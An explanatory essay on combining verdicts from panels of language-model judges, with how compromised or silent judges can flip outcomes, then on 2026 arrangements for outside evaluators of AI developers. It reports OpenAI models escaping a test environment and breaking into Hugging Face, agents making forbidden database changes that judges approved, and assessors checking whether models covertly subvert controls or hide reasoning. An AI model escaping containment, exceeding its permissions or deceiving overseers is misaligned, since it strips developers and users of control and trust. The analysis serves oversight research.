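Developers often ask one language model to grade another's answers, because people cannot grade them all quickly or cheaply enough. But a single judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers or for its own answers, go uncorrected. In 2024, *Replacing Judges with Juries*, by Verga and colleagues, proposed a Panel of LLM (large language model) Evaluators, or PoLL, in which several smaller and cheaper models score the same answer separately. In their experiments, the panel matched or beat a single large judge.

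Anyone who sets up a panel of language-model judges has to decide how to combine the verdicts and what to do when one is missing, as the designers of Tor and of KelpDAO's bridge did. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, and no counting rule fully solves that problem. Because of these shared mistakes, Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent votes.

### How far one judge can move an average

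A yes-or-no vote gives every member the same influence, but an average gives more influence to a member with an extreme score. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) describes PoLL's rule as a plain average and shows that one faulty judge can move it without limit. If four judges score an answer 3, 3, 4 and 4, and a fifth returns 1,000 because its output is garbled, the mean is 202.8.

A larger panel does not remove the problem. If a judge fails on a share *α* of items, and its failed scores differ from the true score by *s* on average, it shifts the mean of *n* judges by

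αs/n.

Dividing by *n* helps only if *s* has a limit, which most grading scales set. On a scale from 0 to 4, one judge can shift the mean by at most 4/*n*, which is 1.33 points on a panel of three and 0.44 on a panel of nine. Software that rejects scores outside the scale therefore prevents unlimited error without changing how the panel combines scores.

A limited shift in the mean score can still change a decision. Suppose three judges would all give a bad item 2 out of 4, and the pass mark is 2.5. An attacker who controls one judge can make that judge give the item a 4, which raises the mean to 2.67, so the item passes. If the same judges voted yes or no, the item would fail by two votes to one.

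### How a median limits the damage

The median, which Tor also uses for relay speeds, lies between the lowest and highest honest scores as long as fewer than half of the judges are faulty. In the example with the garbled score of 1,000, the median is 4. The same limit applies with a trusted counter, where honest members must outnumber compromised ones.

Many judges score several qualities of an answer at once. For panels of such judges, Acharya and colleagues propose RoPoLL, which replaces PoLL's mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores.

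For example, suppose four judges rate an answer's accuracy and clarity from 0 to 5. Three honest judges give (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 4), and a faulty one gives (0, 0). The mean is (2.75, 2.75), which is below every honest score. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all four scores. Here it is (3.5, 3.5), where the line from (0, 0) to (4, 4) crosses the line from (3, 4) to (4, 3), because a point's total distance to the two ends of a line is smallest when the point is on that line. If the faulty judge gave (−1,000, −1,000) instead, the mean would fall to about (−247, −247), but the geometric median would still be (3.5, 3.5).

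Most cases have no such shortcut, so a computer finds the point by repeated averaging. It starts from the mean and gives each judge a weight of one divided by that judge's distance from the current estimate. It then takes the weighted average as the new estimate and repeats until the estimate stops changing. In the example, the first round moves the estimate from 2.75 to 3.24 on both qualities, because the faulty judge is the farthest away and gets the smallest weight.

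The geometric median also withstands any number of faulty judges below one half. Each judge pulls the estimate towards its own scores with the same strength, however far away those scores are. If the estimate drifted far from the honest judges, they would all pull it back in nearly the same direction, and they outnumber the faulty ones. Acharya and colleagues use a bound by the statistician Stanislav Minsker to show how close it stays. If every honest judge's scores lie within a distance *r* of the true ones, and a share *α* of the judges is faulty, the geometric median lies within

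r(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α)

of the true scores. With two faulty judges out of nine, this is 1.04*r*. With four it is 1.67*r*, and with five there is no limit.

Taking the median of each quality separately is simpler and has the same limit of one half. Acharya and colleagues prefer the geometric median because it also accounts for unusual combinations of scores. For example, if the true scores are (2.5, 2.5), a judge that returns (0, 5) gives two scores that are each within the scale but together far from the truth.

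### Tests with deliberately false scores

Acharya and colleagues tested the rule with 13 openly available models, the largest of which had about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest. They combined models into panels of three, replaced up to half of the individual scores with false ones, and measured how far each panel's result was from reference scores, most of which came from human raters. Adding a fourth judge made no clear difference.

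The gap between the plain mean and the geometric median was largest when 40% of the scores were random numbers far outside the scale. On a dataset with scores from 0 to 4, the mean had a typical error of about 4,951 and the geometric median one of 9.2. This comparison overstates the geometric median's advantage. Scores within the scale cannot produce an error as large as 9.2, so limiting every score to the scale would have brought the mean's error below that. With three judges and 40% false scores, at least two of the three scores are false on 35% of items, and no median is reliable on those items.

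Acharya and colleagues ran a more informative test, with false scores inside the scale. In 30% of the judges' replies, they set the score for each quality at random to its lowest or highest value. With the same three judges, the geometric median had an error of 1.18, 19% lower than the plain mean's error of about 1.45. A single judge with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55 with the same share of false replies, although the panel's three judges had only 38 billion parameters between them. The single judge's false replies could not be offset by other judges' scores, so the comparison reflects the benefit of having several judges as well as the benefit of the rule for combining their scores.

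Plain averaging did as well as the geometric median, or better, in several conditions. When nobody tampered with the scores, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% larger than the mean's, although the typical difference was 0.9%. When the false scores were all zeros, or mirror images of the true ones, the two methods' errors differed by at most 0.3 points. When the false scores were the true ones plus random noise, the mean was slightly more accurate, as statistical theory predicts for errors equally likely in either direction.

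Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median as the default, because nobody can choose which kind of failure comes next. This is reasonable for a panel that someone may attack, since the method does only slightly worse in normal use. But the researchers corrupted each judge's replies independently. The geometric median also fails if two of three judges fail together, whether because they share a weakness or because one attacker controls both.

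### Judges whose replies cannot be read

Many judges fail even without an attacker. A program called a parser has to extract the scores from a judge's text reply, which fails if the judge refuses to answer or formats the reply incorrectly. In the study by Acharya and colleagues, extraction failed for an average of 0.6% of replies on one dataset and 3.4% on another. The smallest judge, a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, failed on 33% of a set of multilingual prompts. A panel of three that includes this judge would have at most two readable votes on a third of such prompts.

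A judge whose reply the parser cannot read is a disabled member, and the software can make the failure more harmful by recording a score anyway. Acharya and colleagues note that parsers in practice often substitute a fixed value such as zero. If two judges each give 3 out of 4 and the third returns nothing, dropping the third gives a mean of 3, while recording a zero gives a mean of 2. With a pass mark of 2.5, the zero blocks an item that both working judges approved.

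### Vally's counting base

Some software leaves out any judge that fails to return a valid score. Microsoft's *Grader*, a documentation page for the agent-testing tool Vally, describes a panel that sends a record of an AI agent's actions to several judges at once. If a judge times out, reaches a usage limit or returns an invalid reply, Vally drops it and combines the scores of the others. The panel fails only if every judge fails, so one valid score is enough to produce a result.

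Vally users can combine the judges' scores, which run from 0 to 1, by taking the mean (the default), the median, the lowest score or a majority vote. The default pass mark is 0.5. Under majority voting, an item passes if more than half of the remaining judges score it at or above the pass mark. If they tie, Vally uses their mean score.

Suppose three judges give scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so one approves and two object. The table shows what happens when one objector does not reply.

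| Rule | All three reply | No reply from the 0.4 judge | No reply from the 0.2 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.47, rejected | 0.50, passed | 0.60, passed |
| Median | 0.40, rejected | 0.50, passed | 0.60, passed |
| Lowest score | 0.20, rejected | 0.20, rejected | 0.40, rejected |
| Majority | 1 of 3, rejected | Tie, mean 0.50, passed | Tie, mean 0.60, passed |

One missing reply reverses the result under three of the four rules, even though no judge has changed its verdict. If the rule required two approvals from the original three judges, the item would stay rejected in every column.

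The tie rule decides the outcome under majority voting. If a tie counted as a rejection, the item would fail in both cases. Because Vally falls back on the mean, the result depends on how high or low the remaining scores are. If the approving judge had given 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the judge that gave 0.4 had been the one that didn't reply, the mean would be 0.4 and the item would fail. An owner may choose majority voting to limit the influence of extreme scores, but under this rule they regain that influence whenever an even number of judges reply and split equally.

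The strictest rule is to take the lowest score. Here, that score would still reflect an objection if one reply were missing, but only because two judges objected. If the scores were 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, losing the third judge's reply would remove the only objection.

Dropping failed judges makes sense in routine testing, where a network fault should not count against the agent. It is riskier if the panel controls a gate. Vally records which judges failed, so a user could refuse to act on any result with a judge missing and run the panel again. That would restore a quorum, but it would delay the result whenever a judge is unavailable.

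### Three ways to count approvals

*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) describes a system that sets out how people and AI agents share the work of developing software. Its panel of validators was designed as a gate from the start, and an agent cannot carry out a task until the panel has approved it. Each validator returns a pass, a warning or a blocker. A single blocker stops the task. If there are no blockers, the system compares the number of passes with a threshold, for which "any" is the most lenient rule and "unanimous" is the strictest.

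Prifti and colleagues simulated three validators, with 25,000 trials for each setting, and measured how often each rule accepted bad tasks and rejected good ones. The table gives the results for poor validators, which were right only half the time.

| Rule | Passes needed | Bad tasks approved | Good tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | 10.5% | 52.5% |
| Majority | 2 | 6.1% | 64.9% |
| Unanimous | 3 | 1.6% | 87.6% |

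Raising the threshold reduces false passes and increases false blocks, as Sah and Stiglitz described. But even the most lenient rule lets through only about one bad task in ten, because blockers stop most of the rest. The simulated figures roughly fit a simple model in which each validator blocks half of all bad tasks, passes a quarter and issues a warning on the other quarter. Under that model, the "any" rule without blockers would approve 58% of bad tasks, since that share would receive at least one pass.

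Mistaken blockers alone stopped about 49% of good tasks under both the most lenient and the strictest rules. Requiring unanimity sent another 38.5% to a person because the validators disagreed.

The simulation also exposed a mistake in the code. In the first runs, all the rules gave the same results because the program was counting warnings as approvals, so a validator that flagged a problem helped the task to pass. The developers found the error only because they had worked out in advance that the rules should give different results. This is a good reason to test a panel with invented votes before it controls anything.

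### Members that always approve or always block

Prifti and colleagues then simulated five validators, some of which ignored the task and always returned the same verdict, while the honest ones had an accuracy of 0.7. Their reported rates for bad tasks match, to within about 0.2 percentage points, a model in which each honest validator blocks 70% of bad tasks, issues a warning for 15% and passes 15%. The table shows the share of bad tasks approved under this model as the number of validators that always approve increases.

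| Members that always approve | Any | Majority | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In an ordinary majority vote, an attacker who controls three of five members controls every decision. When any one member can block a task, three compromised members get only 9% of bad tasks through, because both honest members would have to fail to block. With two compromised members, a majority needs just one honest approval, which 39% of bad tasks would receive under the model. Blocking reduces the share that pass to 2.4%. The power to block protects the panel more than the choice of threshold does, at least while the honest members err independently, as they do in the simulation.

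The same power lets one compromised member stop all work. When one validator always returned a blocker, the panel refused every good task under every voting rule. Changing the threshold could not help, because the system checks for blockers before it counts approvals.

Prifti and colleagues defend this decision to fail closed on the grounds that a false pass can go unnoticed, while a false block stops work and the system reports which validator objected and why. They also argue that the disruption is limited, because a person can settle each stoppage and operators can soon see from the log if one validator keeps causing them. Operators can also cap a validator, so that its blockers count only as warnings, or use another validator to watch for unusual patterns of verdicts.

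This argument works well when failures are rare and obvious, but it is weaker against an attacker. A validator that blocks everything sends every task to a person for review until somebody removes or caps it. One that blocks only the tasks an attacker dislikes may look like a strict but honest judge. Capping a validator also removes its power to stop a bad task, so an attacker could try to get an honest one capped. Prifti and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes validators apply their criteria faithfully, and that compromised ones require other defences.

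These results about panels come only from simulations. Prifti and colleagues also tested their system on real programming tasks, and it improved the results, but that test used a single validator whose objections could not stop the work. They point out that ordinary benchmarks cannot show the value of a gate that stops and asks for help, because unfinished tasks count as failures.

### Letting a minority object

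A panel can give objections more weight than approvals without letting a single judge veto an item. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that rejects an item once four of 14 judges object. The judges were language models checking feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of those models as valid or invalid.

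The judges accepted feedback too readily. Most accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. High overall accuracy hid this weakness, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, but still only 53.5% of it, and it accepted just 83.8% of valid feedback.

Jain and colleagues used the panel to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and compared the estimates with the experts' labels. With a simple majority, which needed eight votes for "valid", the worst estimate was off by 14.8 percentage points. Much of that error came from missing votes, which made it harder to reach eight. At first, 9.7% of the judges' replies had no usable label. After the researchers repaired some of them, that share fell to 3.5% and the worst error fell to 4.8 points. With the four-objection rule,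 which they call a minority veto, the worst error was 2.8 points, and missing votes barely affected the result.

Requiring 11 approvals gives the same result as allowing at most three objections when all 14 votes arrive, but it counts every missing vote as an objection. Most of the feedback was valid, so counting a missing vote as no objection was usually right.

That advantage holds only when votes go missing by accident. If exactly four judges vote against a bad item, an attacker who blocks one of those votes gets the item accepted. An attacker can similarly remove a warning flag in Tor by silencing authorities.

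The minority veto also works better for estimating averages than for screening individual items. It accepted 95.5% of valid feedback and caught 30.9% of invalid feedback, while the simple majority caught 19.2% of invalid feedback. In a typical batch of 1,000 items, 75 would be bad. At the minority veto's rates, the panel would catch 23 of those, accept the other 52, and wrongly reject about 42 good items. It would accept 935 items when 925 were good, so the errors would nearly cancel in the total even though more than two thirds of the bad items got through.

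Shared mistakes probably explain part of this weakness. If 14 judges each caught 25% of bad items, rejected 4% of good ones and erred independently, a rule that rejected any item with at least four objections would catch 48% of bad items and reject only 0.2% of good ones.

Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold of four using the experts' labels, so a new panel would need its own labelled examples. When they instead used such labels to estimate and correct for each judge's error rates, the worst error fell to 1.2 points. That method corrects an estimate of a model's overall quality but does not show which individual items to stop.

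### Which votes one judge can change

The judges in another study rejected more often, so a low threshold for objections would have led to more wrong rejections. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) asked seven language models from seven companies to decide whether each of 3,241 computer programs was correct. About 80% of the programs were. The strictest judge rejected 52.6% of them and the most lenient 10.5%. A threshold of four objections out of 14 may suit a panel that approves almost everything but be far too low for a panel with several judges like the strictest one.

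Shu examined when it helps to replace one judge's vote with a different kind of evidence, in this case the result of running about a fifth of the available tests on each program. On a panel of seven, a single replacement can change the outcome only when the vote splits four to three, which happened on 16.2% of the programs.

The following table shows how often each vote split occurred and how many judges on the winning side an attacker would have to compromise to reverse the result.

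| Split among seven judges | Share of programs | Compromised judges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 16.2% | 1 |
| 5 to 2 | 22.8% | 2 |
| 6 to 1 | 31.7% | 3 |
| 7 to 0 | 29.3% | 4 |

An attacker who could compromise any two judges after seeing the votes could therefore reverse up to 39% of the decisions. An attacker who had to choose the two judges in advance could reverse fewer, because in some decisions one or both would already have voted for the losing side.

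The panel was also wrong more often on close votes, with errors on 38% of the four-to-three votes and 14% of the rest. Replacing a randomly chosen judge with the test result raised accuracy on the close votes by 11.2 percentage points. It changed no other outcomes, because changing one vote can reverse only a four-to-three result. The number of effective votes barely changed, from 2.61 to 2.57, so this average measure of independence did not reflect the improvement.

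The choice of which vote to replace also matters. In the table, the last column gives accuracy over all the programs.

| Method | Programs tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven judges alone | None | 82.4% |
| Test replaces a random judge on close votes | 16.2% | 84.3% |
| Test replaces a judge from the majority on close votes | 16.2% | 85.6% |
| Best single judge | None | 87.2% |
| Test alone | All | 87.6% |

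If the replaced vote comes from the majority, the test decides every close vote, as if it had two votes. An attacker therefore gains more by compromising the test than by compromising an ordinary judge.

Even with the improvement, the panel was less accurate than its best judge or the test. Shu accepts that the panel is worth keeping only for another reason, such as a requirement for verdicts from several companies or protection against one judge's failure. The study did not test those benefits. Shu defined a correct program as one that passed all the tests, so a correct program could never fail the smaller set, an advantage that other checks may lack. Replacing one vote cannot correct most of the panel's mistakes, since 370 of its 569 errors were on votes that were not close.

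Panels with an even number of members need a tie rule, which affects which decisions a single vote can reverse. If six judges vote and a tie counts as a rejection, changing one vote can reverse a three-to-three split or a four-to-two approval. It cannot reverse a four-to-two rejection, because one more approval only produces a tie. The margin alone therefore doesn't show which decisions are vulnerable.

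### Judges who agree on the wrong thing

Asking the same judge again adds little if it repeats its mistakes. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had AI agents handle customers' requests to an airline and a shop in 2,160 simulated conversations. A language-model judge read each conversation and decided whether the agent had acted correctly. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But its verdicts matched the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final contents of the database with the correct ones, only 56.2% of the time.

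The material that judges read can sway their verdicts, so agreement among judges who have read the same material is weak evidence that they are right. In one conversation, an agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow anyone to cancel it. The conversation ended politely, and the language-model judge passed it.

Two human annotators examined 120 conversations and confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change to the database in 11 of them. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the version, even when it was given the policy. A stronger model passed six without the policy. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

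A simple program caught all 11 cases without using a language model. It checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent had made one, which was better evidence than the conversation the judges read. However, the benchmark specified whether a change was needed, which a real company would have to work out for itself, and 11 cases are too few to estimate the success rate reliably.

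A majority vote can override that kind of evidence. If two judges read the conversation and one program checked the database, the panel would usually approve a forbidden cancellation by two votes to one. Giving the program a veto would prevent this. However, the program would then have the same power to block good work as a compromised validator in the simulations by Prifti and colleagues, so its owner would need to protect it well.

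Im also tested gates that checked an agent's evidence before it could change the database, asked it to correct rejected changes or handed the case to a person. Without gates, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and the gates did not reduce this significantly. In the cases Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because they worked from a summary that left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. A count of missing votes would not have revealed the problem, because these gates kept returning verdicts.

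## Expert bodies and outside evaluators of AI developers (2019 to 2026)

A panel can lose members without any break-in or flood of traffic if whoever fills its seats leaves them empty or whoever controls the evidence withholds it. The United States, for example, blocked every new appointment to the highest body for trade disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which stopped that body from hearing appeals.

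### The WTO Appellate Body

At the WTO, a panel first hears a trade dispute between governments, and either side can then appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Three members hear each appeal. Members serve four-year terms, and governments fill vacancies by consensus, so one government can block an appointment by objecting.

The United States began blocking all new appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in 2017. The terms of two of the last three members ended on 10 December 2019, and the body could no longer hear new appeals. The last member's term ended on 30 November 2020.

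A government that loses before a panel can use the vacancies to avoid a binding ruling. Governments normally adopt a panel's report almost automatically, because blocking it takes a consensus that includes the winning side. But if the loser appeals, adoption has to wait until the appeal is finished, and an appeal to a body with no members never finishes. Lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". Indonesia made one in December 2022, after a panel upheld the European Union's complaint about Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore.

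A single government can disable the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking new appointments as members' terms expire, until five of its seven seats are empty. Filling a seat requires a consensus, so any one government can prevent it. Stopping a report also requires a consensus, which makes the body's decisions very hard to block.

In a February 2020 report, the United States trade representative defended the country's action by arguing that the Appellate Body had broken its own rules for years. The representative complained, among other things, that the body missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms had ended, reopened panels' findings of fact and treated its earlier rulings as binding precedent. The most serious charge was that it had created obligations that governments had never accepted. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism. In 2019, New Zealand's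 ambassador, David Walker, drafted principles to address it, but the United States did not accept them as a solution.

In 2020, the European Union, China and other members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree in advance to take appeals against one another to three arbitrators, drawn from a pool of ten, and to accept the result. The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, in a dispute between Colombia and the European Union over frozen fries. The United Kingdom joined in June 2025, but the United States has not. The arrangement works only between governments that have given up the option of blocking a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. At the end of 2025, all seven of its seats were still empty, and the United States was still blocking a proposal from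 130 members to start filling them.

### The quorum of the National Labor Relations Board

The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between American employers, workers and unions, has five seats and a quorum of three. The president appoints its members with the Senate's consent.

At the end of 2007, the National Labor Relations Board had four members and expected to lose two, so it delegated its powers to a group of three, one of whom was about to leave. The other two then decided almost 600 cases, on the theory that they were a quorum of the group. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB*, decided by five votes to four on 17 June 2010, the Supreme Court held that the two had no power to decide those cases, because the group had to keep three members.

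The quorum stops two people from exercising the powers of five, but it lets a president disable the board by removing members or not replacing them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, which left two members. Lower courts briefly reinstated her, but in May the Supreme Court allowed the removal to stand while the case continued. Another member's term ended in August, leaving one. The Senate restored the quorum on 18 December 2025 by confirming two new members. The third member's term was due to end on 27 August 2026, and the board would then lose its quorum again unless the Senate had confirmed someone else.

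During such a gap, the board's regional offices can still investigate complaints and run elections. But an employer that loses before one of the board's judges can ask the board to review the decision, and the case then stalls, much as it does at the WTO. Both bodies fail closed in that they issue no ruling, but the effect on the winning side is closer to failing open, because the conduct it complained about can continue.

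### The pledges of September 2026

AI developers have more control over their outside evaluators than governments have over the WTO's judges. Developers can choose who evaluates them, what evaluators see and how long evaluators stay.

These arrangements became a public issue after July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that developers use to share AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, send two employees and a contractor to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent only six days on site and acknowledged leaving much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. The limited time did not stop them from giving a verdict, but it probably made the verdict less reliable.

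In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC (2026). Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values.

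On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but breaking it would not by itself prevent a company from releasing a model.

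Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including one that gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

### Four assessors and four remits

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which it calls pilot assessors, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of each assessor's remit, and Transluce published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Each assessor studies a different part of alignment, which means whether a model does what its developers intend.

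| Assessor | What it examines | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including versions saved during training; training data; records of flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that OpenAI can find and correct faults | The models' internal workings, analysed with Goodfire's own software |
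| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards | Saved versions of the model, its transcripts and the monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

Apollo Research has the most detailed remit, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not provoke models to do so, that models have not tried to do so during use inside the company, and that any reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. The last claim affects how far the others can be trusted, because if models can hide their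 reasoning, attempts inside the company may have gone unnoticed.

OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement, which Mother Jones also cites, that METR's remit is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for assessing alignment. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor models, but they have not agreed on its scope. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. The thezvi blog compares the arrangement to contract work.

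### Four assessors are not four votes

A panel gains accuracy when several members judge the same question, but here most questions have only one assessor. Suppose each of the four assessors finds a serious problem in its own area 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all four examined the same area and one report were enough to flag a problem, they would find it 99.2% of the time. With separate areas, only one assessor can find each problem, so the rate stays at 70%.

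With so few assessors, dividing the work can still be sensible, because covering more areas may be worth more than a second opinion on one. If a model has one serious problem, equally likely to be in any of four areas, four assessors who each examine a different area find it 70% of the time. Four who all examine the same area find it 24.8% of the time, because they never look at the other three.

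Giving each assessor a separate area creates a weakness if the developer can choose which assessor to exclude. If all four examine the area with the problem and the developer excludes one, the other three still find it 97.3% of the time. If each examines a separate area and the developer excludes the one covering the problem, nobody finds it. In the terms used for attacks, each flag then has a single voter, and disabling that voter (*d* = 1) removes the only verdict.

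The assessors' remits overlap somewhat. Apollo Research and METR both look for misbehaviour that arises in training, so METR might notice something that Apollo Research missed if they study the same training run. If another assessor reports a problem, Transluce could also find that OpenAI's tests would have missed it. But these overlaps are incidental, and if two assessors rely on the same records from OpenAI, omissions in those records could mislead both.

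### No published rule for a joint verdict

Transluce's terms and the passages that thezvi quotes from OpenAI and Apollo Research contain no rule for combining the four assessors' findings and give no assessor the power to block a release. The companies may have agreed on something privately, but there is no public threshold *k*, total it is counted against, or statement of what happens if an assessor cannot reach a conclusion.

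Under the published terms, the assessments are advisory reviews in Jarmak's sense, and OpenAI can act before receiving them. This fits the company's earlier position. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. According to a reposted CSO Online article (2026), OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that the government test the most capable models before release but argued that regulators should not decide whether companies can deploy them.

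The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board comes closest to being able to block a release. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Transluce will give the committee a complete, unredacted report and can take complaints to it. If an assessor finds a serious problem, the committee would decide whether to act on it.

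Timing also limits what the public can learn before a release. Transluce works with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement forbids it to publish results about such models. If it found a dangerous fault in one, it could tell the committee, but its public report would cover only released models. Transluce's first pilot also leaves out how OpenAI's test results affect the company's release decisions. The two organisations intend to cover that in a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

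An evaluator can also abstain. Apollo Research lists Claude Opus 4.6 among the models it has examined, but notes that it declined to provide a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model in February 2026. If release had required approval from every evaluator, Apollo's abstention would have blocked it.

### Access that the company controls

OpenAI decides what each assessor sees. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. During its six weeks, starting in early December, Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI can refuse. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

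Conversations with employees are restricted too. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

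Some limits are reasonable, because an assessor with full access could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. But the restrictions on conversations keep assessors from hearing evidence that documents may not contain. For example, an employee can point out a test that nobody ran, which would not appear in a list of completed tests.

Short deadlines have a similar effect. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days to evaluate it. NPR reports that SecureBio received four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and still delivered a report, but it gave no verdict on the questions it dropped.

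### What a refused attestation reveals

The new agreements let assessors tell readers about some of these gaps. Apollo Research cannot publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for them merely because a finding is unfavourable.

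Transluce has similar rights. It keeps editorial control of its report, though OpenAI can see the report in advance and request redactions. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. These terms are better than METR's in June 2026, when it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

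The right to report a company's refusal is a partial remedy. Such a report explains why a verdict is missing, so readers do not mistake silence for approval. The verdict is still missing, however, and how much readers can infer from a refusal depends on how often the company refuses for innocent reasons.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the statements an assessor wants to use would damage the company, and that the company refuses to attest to 80% of these. If it also refuses 10% of the harmless statements, a refused statement has a 47% chance of being damaging. If it refuses half of the harmless ones, the chance falls to 15%. A company can therefore make each refusal less informative by often refusing on grounds of confidentiality, without hiding that it refused.

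The remedy also covers only information that reaches an assessor. If an employee never speaks, the assessor has nothing to submit for OpenAI to attest to or refuse.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, prompting a dispute over whether employees will speak. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

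OpenAI disputed this account, saying it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was completing contracts with them. According to thezvi, all three researchers had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that, in his last week, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised.

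The public record does not settle why OpenAI dismissed them. The two explanations could both be partly true, since sharing information with an evaluator can also break a company's confidentiality rules. Even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss the three, fewer employees will talk to assessors if they think they could lose their jobs for it. Clear rules about what employees may say to assessors, with protection for those who follow them, would reduce this risk.

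### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has reason to avoid unfavourable findings, even without a bribe. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after a critical report.

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR took no payment for its work on the Hugging Face attack, but NPR reports that it has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, because they give it free use of their products and access to unreleased models. An evaluator that takes no fees can therefore still depend on a company that can end its access.

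Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which it justified by the urgency of the work. The two companies have a separate business relationship to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by other companies. When NPR asked about this possible conflict of interest, Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address it. Anthropic has said that money for evaluation should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

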